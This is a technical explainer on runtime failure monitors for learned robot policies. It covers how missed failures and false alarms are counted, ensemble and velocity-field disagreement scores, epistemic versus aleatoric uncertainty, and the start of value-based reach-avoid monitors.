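# Runtime failure monitors for learned robot policies and the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms

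## What a failure monitor decides and how its errors are counted

A runtime failure monitor is a program that watches a robot at work and raises an alarm when the robot is failing or about to fail. The robots covered here are controlled by a learned policy, a program (nearly always a neural network) that maps the robot's observations to its next action. The most common training method is imitation learning, in which a person steers the robot through the task a few dozen or a few hundred times and the network learns to reproduce the person's actions.

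Learned robot policies fail on some fraction of their attempts at tasks such as closing a box or tucking a chair under a table. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) gives the usual formal definition of a monitor as a function that takes all observations and actions so far and returns a score measuring how far the attempt has departed from a normal successful one. The alarm goes off the first time the score passes a threshold. At any threshold, the monitor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm during an attempt that would have succeeded. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed failures.

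### How a learned policy runs

A policy works in a loop. It takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often a written instruction, and predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions predicted at once. The robot executes the first part of the chunk, and the policy then predicts a new one from fresh images. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a chair-pushing robot executed the first 4 actions of each 16-action chunk before the policy predicted again, so the last 12 actions of one chunk covered the same moments as the first 12 of the next. Other policies use shorter chunks, some with only one action. A large policy that turns images and an instruction into actions is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the start to success, failure or the time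 limit.

Small errors compound in this loop. Suppose the hand ends a chunk five millimetres to the left of where the human demonstrator would have had it. The next image differs a little from every image in the training data, the next prediction is a little worse, and the hand drifts further. A mismatch between the conditions of training and those of use is called distribution shift, and inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The shift can come from outside, as when somebody puts a larger box on the table, or from the policy's own mistakes. Agia and colleagues encountered the second kind when they tried setting their monitor's threshold on the human demonstrations instead of on the policy's own successful rollouts. False alarms rose significantly, which they attributed to this drift, because even successful rollouts looked abnormal compared with the demonstrations.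 In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) names distribution shift and compounding errors among the main causes of unreliability in learned policies outside the laboratory.

None of this shows in the policy's output, because the network returns a chunk of actions for every input and has no separate output to indicate that a situation is unfamiliar. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that general-purpose policies tend to execute erratic actions confidently in unfamiliar conditions.

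Some policies output a number that looks like confidence, but it can be a poor guide. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, tested OpenVLA, a VLA whose benchmark version was trained on exactly one wording of each instruction. Rewording the instruction cut its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. They then gave it four wordings, including the training one, and used whichever produced the action with the highest probability. This method selected the training wording in 37% of decisions, compared with 25% by chance. Comparing several separately trained copies of a policy does not always help either. In *TAIL-Safe* (2026), when a policy failed under familiar conditions, five copies tended to produce the same wrong action.

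### One rollout, from the request to the alarm

*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024) simulates an arm that lifts a mug or a bowl from a table, in 0.1-second steps with a 50-second limit. An invented rollout on such a task might go like this.

| Time | What happens | What a monitor has to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Somebody asks for the red mug; the arm is at rest | The request and the starting state |
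| 3 s | The hand approaches two centimetres too far left | Fresh images, and a chunk to compare with the one before |
| 6 s | The fingers close on the rim | A grip that looks almost normal |
| 8 s | The mug slips and rolls behind a bowl | A visible change in the scene |
| 8–50 s | The hand closes on air, again and again | The lack of progress |
| 50 s | Time runs out | The outcome itself |

An alarm at 0 or 3 seconds could save the attempt. By 8 seconds the mug has already fallen, though the robot might still fetch it. An alarm at 40 seconds only prevents ten seconds of futile motion.

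How much an alarm helps depends on the response it triggers. In the mug experiments, the robot stops and asks for help, or proposes another object that it can lift. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) hands a walking robot over to a separate balancing policy when a fall looks unavoidable. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) compared three responses for simulated arms: carry on; run a fixed recovery script (freeze, let go of whatever the gripper holds, back away) and then resume; or stop, reset the scene and start over. They saved the full state of the simulator and policy at regular points and ran the first two responses many times from each one. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained any saved point from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. Adding the recovery script raised that number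 to 34. In the other 32, an alarm at any saved point would have left less than an even chance of finishing the attempt with either response.

They used a formula to calculate the effect of stopping and starting over. A correct alarm saves the remaining seconds of an attempt that would have failed, while a false one adds a reset and a whole new attempt. By this formula, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first instant would lose its advantage once it interrupted more than about 2.0 to 3.3% of the rollouts that would have succeeded. The formula counts time and resets but not harm such as a broken mug or an injured hand, so a team guarding against damage could accept many more false alarms.

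### Open-loop and closed-loop monitors

An open-loop monitor scores the policy's prediction for the current input without modelling the result of executing it. A closed-loop monitor scores what happens when the policy runs in its environment, either predicted beforehand or observed during the rollout. Jeong and colleagues built one of each. Their open-loop monitor compares the actions proposed by five trained copies of the policy and stops the robot when they vary too much. Their closed-loop monitor is a learned function that estimates, before the arm moves, whether running the policy from the current state would lift the mug without dropping it.

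Disagreement among copies of a policy does not reliably indicate failure. Five copies may disagree about whether to approach a mug from the left or the right when both would work, or they may agree on a grasp that will slip. A closed-loop monitor can in principle judge both cases correctly, but it needs either a model that predicts what will happen next or time to watch the robot act.

"Open-loop" and "closed-loop" also have other meanings in this literature. In the humanoid work, they describe ways of testing a monitor. Open-loop metrics score its predictions alone, while closed-loop metrics measure what happens when its alarms trigger a takeover of the robot. In *RESCUE*, the recovery script is "open-loop" because the arm runs through it without camera feedback. It helps to check which sense applies when a paper claims that a closed-loop monitor beats an open-loop one.

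### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical test of 200 rollouts, the policy fails in 40 and succeeds in 160. The monitor raises an alarm in 30 of the failures and 16 of the successes.

| | Policy failed | Policy succeeded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 30 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) | 46 |
| No alarm | 10 (false negatives) | 144 (true negatives) | 154 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

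"Positive" here means failure, just as a positive medical test indicates disease. Every commonly used measure is a ratio of numbers from this table.

| Measure | What it answers | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | What share of failures did the monitor flag? | 30 / 40 | 75% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | What share of failures did it miss? | 10 / 40 | 25% |
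| False-positive rate (FPR) | What share of successes did it flag? | 16 / 160 | 10% |
| True-negative rate (TNR) | What share of successes did it leave alone? | 144 / 160 | 90% |
| Precision | What share of alarms were right? | 30 / 46 | 65% |
| Accuracy | What share of all verdicts were right? | (30 + 144) / 200 | 87% |
| Balanced accuracy | What is the average of TPR and TNR? | (75% + 90%) / 2 | 0.825 |

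Accuracy overstates how well a monitor works when the policy usually succeeds. Because 80% of these rollouts succeed, a monitor that never raises an alarm would be 80% accurate. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

Precision matters to whoever responds to the alarms, and it falls when failures are rare even if the TPR and FPR stay the same. It can also determine whether acting on alarms helps at all. *MOON* (2026) studied software agents that follow written directions through buildings, with a recovery policy that takes over at an alarm. On one benchmark, the takeover rescued 43.7% of the alarmed attempts that would have failed and ruined 44.7% of those that would have succeeded. This was a net gain only because most alarms were correct. Without the takeover, 28.8% of the alarmed attempts would have succeeded, and the gain would have vanished if that share had been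 49.4%.

A rate differs from a joint share, which divides one cell by all the rollouts. In the invented test, the joint share of true positives is 30 / 200, or 15%, while the TPR is 75%. Some papers label joint shares as rates. Jeong and colleagues report that their open-loop monitor has a "TPR" of 27.45%, an "FNR" of 5.26%, an "FPR" of 32.65% and a "TNR" of 34.61% on the lifting task. A true TPR and FNR must add up to 100%, since every failure is either flagged or missed. These two add up to 32.71%, and all four add up to 100% apart from rounding, so they are joint shares. The real TPR is 27.45 / 32.71, or 84%, so the monitor misses about one failure in six, rather than the nearly three in four that the printed "TPR" implies. Its weakness is a real FPR of 49%.

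The same row also reports an F1-score (which combines precision and TPR) of 0.65, but that value is correct only if success is the positive class. The rest of the row treats failure as the positive class, which would give an F1-score of 0.59. Papers also code outcomes differently, with Y = 1 meaning success in *Progress Probes* and failure in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026).

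Raw counts avoid most of this and show how much evidence supports a percentage. *OGAM* (2026) reports them for a monitor it tested on several VLAs given reworded instructions. The monitor stopped 58 of 67 failures of OpenVLA and 13 of 15 failures of its successor, OpenVLA-OFT. Both rates round to 87%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is 76 to 93% for the first and 62 to 96% for the second.

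### AUROC and detection time

All the rates above are for one threshold. To judge the score itself, researchers move the threshold through its whole range, plot the TPR against the FPR at each setting and measure the area under the resulting curve, the AUROC. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. If three failures score 9, 7 and 4 and four successes score 6, 3, 2 and 1, the failure scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. A score no better than chance gets 0.5. The five copies in *TAIL-Safe* that agreed on the same wrong actions reached 0.525.

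A failure score can reach a high AUROC without predicting failure if failed rollouts last longer than successful ones. In the *RESCUE* simulations, every failure lasted until the time limit of 220 steps, so elapsed time alone would give an AUROC of 1.0 against any set of successes that finished sooner. A score that adds up over the rollout can also gain part of its AUROC from this difference in length. Comparing failures and successes at the same elapsed time removes this effect.

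*Calibrated Latent Probing* reports a variant called early AUROC, which counts only alarms raised before the failure happens and averages the true-positive rate over false-positive rates from 0 to 0.4 instead of from 0 to 1. A monitor that guesses scores at most 0.2 on this variant, so 0.5, which is chance level for standard AUROC, is a respectable result.

Detection time is the time of the first alarm in a failed rollout, and papers usually report its mean. The mean covers only the failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses most failures can still appear fast. Agia and colleagues measured this on a simulated task of covering an object with a cloth, under unfamiliar conditions. A score of action consistency caught 9% of the failures, with a mean detection time of 7.7 seconds, while a vision-language model that watched the video caught 79%, with a mean of 12.0 seconds. Rollouts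 on this task end at 13 seconds, so the vision-language model's alarms left about one second to act on average.

The time from the start of the rollout to the alarm is also a poor guide to whether the alarm came before the failure. *Calibrated Latent Probing* recorded when failures happened for a VLA called π0.5 on a set of simulated household tasks. Failures in which the robot went for the wrong object happened at 6.8 seconds on average, and those in which it fumbled the final placement happened at 15.2 seconds. An alarm at 10 seconds would typically come after the first kind of failure and before the second. *ReAP* (2026) therefore measures the alarm time relative to the onset of the failure, which a separate model locates in the recorded images. By that measure, one older monitor gave the longer average warning on OpenVLA but flagged only a limited share of the failures, so the timing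 figure again needs to be reported with the TPR.

### What counts as a failure, an alarm and an outcome

Two teams can run the same monitor on the same robot and count its errors differently. One reason is that they may define failure differently. Agia and colleagues label a rollout by whether the robot completes the task within the time limit. Their box-closing task succeeds if all three lids are shut within 24 seconds, so a robot that shuts the last lid at 25 seconds fails, while one that cracks a lid but finishes in time succeeds. They removed such damaging successes by hand from the rollouts used to set thresholds, because a monitor calibrated on them would treat the damage as normal. Jeong and colleagues also count a rollout as a failure if the robot enters a forbidden state at any point, such as gripping with no object in hand. Suppose the arm in the invented rollout had picked the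 mug up again and lifted it at 20 seconds. The rollout would be a success by the first definition and a failure by the second, so an alarm at 8 seconds would be false under the first and true under the second.

Error rates also depend heavily on whether errors are counted per rollout or per step. Agia and colleagues count per rollout. One alarm at any step of a failed rollout is a true positive, and a successful rollout is a true negative only if the monitor stays silent throughout. Suppose a monitor checks the robot 500 times per rollout, with a per-step FPR of 0.1%. If the checks were independent, 39% of successful rollouts would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999<sup>500</sup>). Neighbouring checks are made on nearly the same scene, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be many times the per-step rate. The per-rollout rate is closer to what people who have to answer alarms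 experience. However, counting per rollout can treat an unrelated alarm as a correct detection. For example, an alarm triggered by a shadow in the first second counts as correct if the robot drops a mug 40 seconds later for some other reason.

Some authors include timing in their accuracy measure. Römer and colleagues report timestep-wise accuracy, which gives a correct alarm more credit the earlier it comes. Their monitor averaged 0.72 on balanced accuracy and 0.60 on this measure. The rule for combining scores also affects the errors. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when a score for unfamiliar observations and a score for uncertain actions have both passed their thresholds, and it caught 91% of failures. When either score alone could raise the alarm, warnings came earlier, but there were many more false alarms.

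The hardest problem arises when an alarm stops the robot, because nobody then learns how the rollout would have ended, and the table can't be filled in without that outcome. Suppose the monitor in the invented test had halted the robot at each of its 46 alarms. Its TPR and FPR now depend on how the testers record the halted rollouts, even though the monitor behaves exactly as before. If they record every halted rollout as a failure, the 16 false alarms count as correct, so the FPR drops to zero and the TPR rises to 46 / 56, or 82%. If they record the halted rollouts as accidents averted, and so as successes, the TPR drops to zero and the FPR rises to 46 / 190, or 24%.

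So the label has to record what would have happened without the alarm. Jeong and colleagues define a true positive as an alarm where the robot "would have actually failed", and they get the label by running the policy to the end in simulation. Agia and colleagues record complete rollouts first and then run the monitors on the recordings, which also works for a physical robot. Their test on the chair-pushing robot used ten successful and ten failed rollouts, so each rollout changed the TPR or FPR by ten percentage points. A recording cannot show whether acting on the alarm would have helped. To test that, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 128,340 restarts from saved simulator states. The humanoid study let the monitor take control when it raised an alarm, and reported how often the robot fell and how often the monitor intervened. Those two figures describe the robot and its monitor together,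 and readers cannot calculate a TPR or FPR from them.

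## Ensemble monitors and disagreement between copies of the policy

The five-copy monitor built by Jeong and colleagues belongs to one of the simplest families of failure monitor, which treats disagreement between copies of the policy as a warning. Copies that started from different random weights should produce nearly the same output in the kinds of situation the demonstrations cover, because the demonstrations determine the right action there. In other situations, nothing in their training forced them to match.

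### From the copies to an alarm

1. Train M copies of the policy on the same demonstrations, each from its own random starting weights. Some teams also resample or reorder the data for each copy.
2. At each prediction step, feed the current observation to all M copies and collect their actions $a_1, \dots, a_M$.
3. Compute the mean action $\bar a$ and the variance $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (a_m - \bar a)^2$. If the action has several components, or the policy predicts a chunk, average the variance over all of them.
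4. Raise the alarm if the variance exceeds a threshold.

*SAFE-CHEM* (2026), a controller for chemistry robots, uses this kind of variance and executes the mean of the copies' actions. It assumes that the variance grows in proportion to the policy's prediction error as the robot moves away from the expert's data.

Components in different units, such as metres and radians, need rescaling before averaging, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate, which can make the threshold unreliable. A threshold can also be wrong if the software computes the variance across M copies by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which makes the variance of five copies 25% larger.

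### Origin in imitation learning

The method grew out of a safety problem in training. In DAgger, a half-trained policy controls the robot part of the time while an expert supplies the correct action for every state the robot reaches. This gives the policy training data on its own mistakes, but the robot may crash. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer's *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) let the policy act only while its mean action was within a set distance of the expert's (the discrepancy rule) and the variance of the ensemble stayed below a threshold (the doubt rule). Their earlier *DropoutDAgger* (2017) obtained a spread of actions from one network through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each query. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, with the standard deviation in place of the variance.

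A deployed robot usually has no expert action to compare with, so only the doubt rule can be used for runtime monitoring. Menda and colleagues tested it separately from the discrepancy rule on a simulated pendulum with ten networks, adjusting both rules so that each let the policy act in the same fraction of all states. The states allowed by the doubt rule clustered around the training data, while many of those allowed by the discrepancy rule lay in scattered regions where the policy and the expert happened to agree, some of them dangerous. On a simulated running robot with five networks, the doubt rule also produced a better policy for the same drop in the score that policy and expert achieved together.

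These results depend on assumptions that Menda and colleagues stated. The expert must keep a margin from danger, so that unfamiliar states tend to be the risky ones, and must mostly do the task one way. The first assumption fails at what they call bottlenecks, where the expert often has to pass close to an unsafe state.

They also left open how to choose the thresholds. One option is to use a high quantile of the ensemble's variance on the expert's own data. Disagreement-regularised imitation learning (DRIL) does this during training and penalises the policy whenever the variance exceeds that threshold. However, in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), the variance often stayed below the threshold for policies that draw their actions from a Beta distribution, which has fixed upper and lower limits. Nearly every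 step therefore earned a positive reward. A runtime monitor with the same threshold would rarely have raised an alarm.

### Two cases with numbers

Suppose a cart approaches an obstacle, and its action is a steering command from −1 (hard left) to +1 (hard right). Suppose also that a robot arm lowers its gripper onto a mug, and its action is a position along the rim from 0 to 1. Each robot has a monitor that measures disagreement among five copies of its policy, with a threshold of 0.1.

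| | Actions of the five copies | Mean | Variance | Alarm? | What would have happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart | −1, −1, +1, +1, +1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | Yes | Both routes are safe, so the alarm is false |
| Gripper | 0.49, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00008 | No | The mug slips, so the monitor misses a failure |

Raising the threshold above 0.96 would remove the false alarm. But any threshold low enough to catch the bad grasp would also stop the cart, because the bad grasp scored lower than the false alarm.

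Whether the first alarm is false also depends on which action the robot executes. The cart passes the obstacle safely if it follows any one copy. If it instead executes the mean, as in EnsembleDAgger and *SAFE-CHEM*, it steers at 0.2, nearly straight ahead, and may well hit the obstacle, so the alarm would be correct.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Uncertainty about an action has two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more demonstrations of the right kind reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data themselves, as when demonstrators pass an obstacle on either side, and more demonstrations leave it as it is. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard formula for splitting the variance of an action $a$:

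$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $x$ is the observation and $\theta$ stands for the weights of one copy. The aleatoric term is the average spread of actions within a copy, and the epistemic term is the spread of the copies' average actions.

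Many current policies are generative: they start from random noise and can return a different valid action each time. Suppose 40% of the demonstrators steered left (−1), the rest steered right (+1), and all five copies have learned this split exactly. Each copy then has an average action of 0.2 and a variance of 0.96. These averages are identical, so the epistemic term is zero and the whole 0.96 is aleatoric.

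Now suppose the data were so thin that two copies learned always to go left and three always to go right. Each copy's actions have no variance, so the entire variance of 0.96 is epistemic. A monitor that draws one action from each copy can get −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, and therefore the same raw variance, in both situations.

Policies that return one fixed action have a different problem, because their copies can all agree on a wrong action. Training on squared error pushes such a network towards the average of the demonstrated actions, so all five copies could output 0.2 and steer into the obstacle. EnsembleDAgger excludes this case by assuming that the expert has only one way of doing the task.

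With a generative policy, it is safer for a monitor to compare the copies' whole distributions of actions than to draw many actions from each copy and compare only the averages. Comparing averages isolates the epistemic term of the formula, but it can miss a disagreement. A copy that turns left or right with equal probability has the same average action as one that always drives straight ahead.

### Velocity-field disagreement

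Römer and colleagues derived a score of this kind in 2026 for policies trained by flow matching, which turns noise into an action chunk in small steps. Training pairs a random noise chunk $x_0$ with a demonstrated chunk $x_1$ and picks a point on the straight line between them, $x_s = (1-s)x_0 + s x_1$, where the flow time $s$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished action). The network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from that point and the observation.

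When the robot runs, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of length 0.1 along the predicted velocities. Some noise samples become left turns and others become right turns, so one network can represent both routes.

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) compares the velocities that different copies predict for the same half-formed chunk. For M copies, N steps and an observation $o$, the score is

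$$u(o) = \frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0} \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_{s} \frac{s}{1-s} \left\lVert v_i\big(x_s^{(i)}, o\big) - v_j\big(x_s^{(i)}, o\big) \right\rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ is the velocity predicted by copy $i$ and $x_s^{(i)}$ is the chunk that copy $i$ has formed by flow time $s$. The calculation follows copy $i$ from noise to action. At each step it feeds the same chunk to copy $j$ and takes the squared difference between the two velocities, then averages over pairs of copies and draws of noise. The weight $s/(1-s)$ is 0 at the first of the ten steps, 1 at the sixth and 9 at the last, so a difference counts most when the chunk is almost finished.

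The weight comes from a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Epistemic uncertainty can be written as the average KL divergence of each copy's distribution from the pooled distribution of all copies, and the average divergence between pairs of copies is at least as large. Römer and colleagues proved that, for two flow-matching distributions, this pairwise divergence equals the integral over $s$ of the expected squared velocity difference times $s/(1-s)$. The score therefore estimates an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. In most of their experiments, they computed it from only two copies.

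In the cart example, suppose one copy is denoising an action chunk into a left turn. Halfway through, both copies receive the partly denoised chunk, which already leans left. If both have learned both routes, both predict a velocity towards the finished left turn, and the difference between their velocities is close to zero, although the raw variance was 0.96. If the second copy has learned only the right turn, its velocity points the other way and the score is high. VFD thus removes the aleatoric false alarm, but it does not detect the bad grasp, because every copy turns the noise into the same wrong action.

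For the same set of copies, the method of comparing them affects how well their disagreement tracks failure. Römer and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a policy's uncertainty on a task and its failure rate there. For SmolVLA, a small open VLA, the distance between actions that two copies generated from independent noise gave a correlation of 0.50, and VFD gave 0.71. For FastWAM, a larger policy built on a video model, the action distance gave −0.12 and VFD gave 0.44.

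### How well VFD detects failures

Römer and colleagues tested VFD as a runtime monitor in three settings. In Push-T, a simulated task, the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target under familiar conditions. LIBERO-Plus changes the camera, lighting, background, sensor noise, object layout or the robot's starting pose in simulated household tasks. On a real arm, the policy moved bowls and a Lego brick with unfamiliar objects, such as fruit, in the background. For each task, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the highest scores in 20 successful rollouts (10 on the real arm).

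They compared VFD with four other scores: two detectors of unfamiliar observations (logpZO and random network distillation), an action-consistency score (STAC), and action-chunk entropy.

| Setting | Test rollouts | Policy's success rate | TPR of VFD | TNR of VFD | Balanced accuracy of VFD | Best other score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 200 | 20% | 38% | 89% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
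| LIBERO-Plus | 1,800 | 49% | 92% | 66% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Real arm | 152 | 56% | 60% | 87% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Average | | | 63% | 81% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

VFD's average balanced accuracy was 8 points higher than that of logpZO, the second-best score overall. Its lead over the second-best score in each setting was smaller on LIBERO-Plus (4 points) and the real arm (3 points), because the second-best method varied by setting. For a team that already knows its setting, the gain should be closer to those smaller figures.

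Most of VFD's advantage over the two novelty detectors came from fewer false alarms. Its average true negative rate was 81%, against 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation. On LIBERO-Plus, both novelty detectors caught 99% of failures but flagged nearly two-thirds of the successes. The policy often succeeded despite a new background or lighting, and VFD distinguished those rollouts from real failures more often than the novelty detectors did.

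VFD's false alarms also rose under changed conditions. A threshold at the 90th percentile should give an FPR of about 10%, and on Push-T the FPR was 11%. On LIBERO-Plus it was 34%, because the threshold was set on unchanged tasks, and it reached 46% when the camera was moved. With the moved camera, action-chunk entropy had a slightly higher balanced accuracy than VFD, 0.73 against 0.72.

VFD flagged only 38% of failures in Push-T, the setting without any shift in conditions. On the real arm, it caught 86% of failures in placing a bowl on a plate, 64% in stacking bowls, and 30% in pulling a Lego brick off its base, dropping it into a drawer and closing the drawer. On the drawer task, logpZO caught 72% of failures with a TNR of 69%, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for VFD. VFD may miss failures there because a slipping brick or a jammed drawer gives little warning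 in the predicted actions, but this is a guess.

The real-arm TPR is less certain than the ±0.02 spread that Römer and colleagues report suggests. That spread reflects variation across three sets of calibration rollouts, but the test contained only 67 failures, so sampling error alone would give a TPR of 60% a margin of roughly ±12 percentage points. The alarms also came fairly late, on average at about 50% of the length of the longest rollout, compared with around 15% for the novelty detectors.

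### The cost of extra copies

A second copy must be trained separately and adds computation to every prediction. To save time, Römer and colleagues' runtime version follows only the path of the policy that controls the robot and compares velocities at a few flow times. They measured the added time on the real-arm policy, which takes 170 milliseconds to predict a chunk by itself.

| Source of disagreement | Flow times compared | Chunks per prediction | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy alone |
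| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four copies | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| Two copies | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| Two copies | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| Policy and a copy with perturbed weights | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms | 1.17× |

This arm executes 15 actions from each chunk at 15 actions a second, which leaves one second between predictions, and even the four-copy version finishes in that time. For a team that can train them, the two additional copies are worth more than any of the savings lower in the table.

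The method in the last row needs no second training run. Römer and colleagues made the second copy by adding random noise to the policy's weights once. Balanced accuracy stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 over a range of noise strengths, but it dropped below 0.46, worse than guessing, when they perturbed the vision-language part too strongly. Checking for this requires some rollouts with known failures, which the rest of the method does not need.

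Lee and Har built a full monitor on the same idea. They ran the original policy and four perturbed variants from the same noise and took the variance of the five actions. As a control, they drew five actions from the unperturbed policy with different noise and calculated the variance in the same way. The control mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, so the comparison tests whether distinguishing it from epistemic uncertainty helps to predict failure. On three sets of simulated tasks with moved objects, the perturbed variants reached AUROCs of 0.961, 0.891 and 0.640, and the control reached 0.943, 0.848 and 0.484. The gain was small where the control already worked well. Both methods use the highest score in each rollout, and failed rollouts usually last longer, so length may have raised all six figures.

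Other substitutes for an ensemble use a single set of weights. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the policy's internal representation of an observation lies from those of its training data. The resulting score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as two-copy VFD did (correlations of 0.77 and 0.75, respectively). Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes of GPU time, compared with 38.8 minutes for VFD.

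A Laplace approximation instead fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, from which one can draw variants of the policy. Römer and colleagues tried this on the last layer of SmolVLA. It took about five hours per version of the policy, compared with 30 minutes to fine-tune a second copy, and its scores tracked task success much less well. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) reports a form that needs only one pass over the training data and stores at most about 1% as many parameters as an ensemble. It detected failures almost as well as trained ensembles on robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

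### Failures on which the copies agree

Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would measure only how well the training data determine the action, and a fully determined action can still fail. Suppose thousands of demonstrations show a robot gripping mugs by the rim, and the robot then has to grip a mug with a wet rim that its cameras do not detect. Every copy of the policy reproduces the demonstrated grip, so the disagreement is close to zero even though the mug falls.

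Copies with the same design and training data can also learn the same mistakes, as the five in *TAIL-Safe* did. Shared mistakes are more likely with large policies, because few teams can afford to train several from scratch. Römer and colleagues fine-tuned all their copies from one pretrained policy, so every copy would share any pretraining error that survived fine-tuning.

Some failures come from chance during execution, so no score of the starting situation can predict them. Keller and colleagues ran a policy three times from each of 50 starting positions on ten tasks. After some fine-tuning, 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts from the same position. VFD, applied to the first image, had an AUROC of only 0.55 (95% interval 0.51 to 0.60) for identifying which positions within a task were more likely to fail. Much of its success at ranking whole tasks came from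 separating those the training data covered from those it didn't. A count of demonstrations per task did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.82. Römer and colleagues set thresholds and counted errors separately for each task and scored every later prediction too, so their runtime results do not have this particular weakness.

Disagreement also doesn't measure how much harm an error would cause. Menda and colleagues pointed out that a robot far from any wall can deviate a good deal from the expert's action without harm, while close to the wall a small deviation causes a crash. If two copies differ by five centimetres, they get the same score in both places. To tell these cases apart, a monitor has to estimate where the action leads. Jeong and colleagues found that a monitor that does this was less pessimistic than their ensemble.

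An ensemble can help here if its members predict the robot's movement instead of its next action. *TRIAGE* (2026) uses the gap between the state such an ensemble predicted and the state the robot reached as its epistemic signal. A large gap suggests that the robot no longer responds as it did in training, for example because it is carrying a heavier load, and the controller then damps its actions. A separate signal for noisy sensors triggers a correction of the observations. The epistemic signal is available only after the robot has moved, but it can reveal a changed response even when every copy of the policy would have chosen the same action.

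## Value-based monitors that sum reward or track safety and goal-reaching

A value-based monitor predicts how the attempt will turn out, rather than comparing actions as an ensemble does. It uses a value function, a learned function that takes the robot's current state and returns one number summarising what will happen if the policy stays in control.

In principle, a monitor could get that number at runtime by copying the scene into a simulator and running the policy to the end. But every check would need an accurate copy of the scene and a complete simulated rollout. Training a value function does this work beforehand, so each check on the real robot needs only one pass through a network.

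Reinforcement learning usually scores a rollout by adding up rewards. Reach-avoid analysis, from control theory, scores it by whether the robot reached its goal without entering a forbidden state. The same rollout can score well by one measure and poorly by the other.

### Adding up rewards

The designer assigns a reward $r(s)$ to each state, for example 1 for reaching the goal, a negative number for touching a wall and 0 otherwise. The reward-sum score of a state is the expected total of all rewards from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

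$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k})\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. The monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

Nobody has to compute the infinite sum, because the score satisfies a Bellman equation, which links each state to the next:

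$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the state the robot reaches after one step of the policy. Each training update moves the network's prediction for $s$ towards $r(s) + \gamma V(s')$. Over many updates, the effect of a reward at the goal spreads back to distant states. Jeong and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, RewardSum, to compare with their own.

### Reaching the goal without entering a forbidden state

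Their own monitor uses two margin functions. The goal margin $l(s)$ is at or below zero when the robot is at its goal, and the failure margin $h(s)$ is above zero when the robot is in a forbidden state. Both are often signed distances. For a cart in a corridor, $l$ could be the remaining distance to the goal region, and $h$ could be how far the cart overlaps a wall, with a negative value when the cart is clear of the wall.

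If the policy and the world are both deterministic, each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, and its reach-avoid value is

$$V(s_0) = \min_{\tau}\; \max\Big\{\, l(s_\tau),\; \max_{\kappa \le \tau} h(s_\kappa) \Big\}$$

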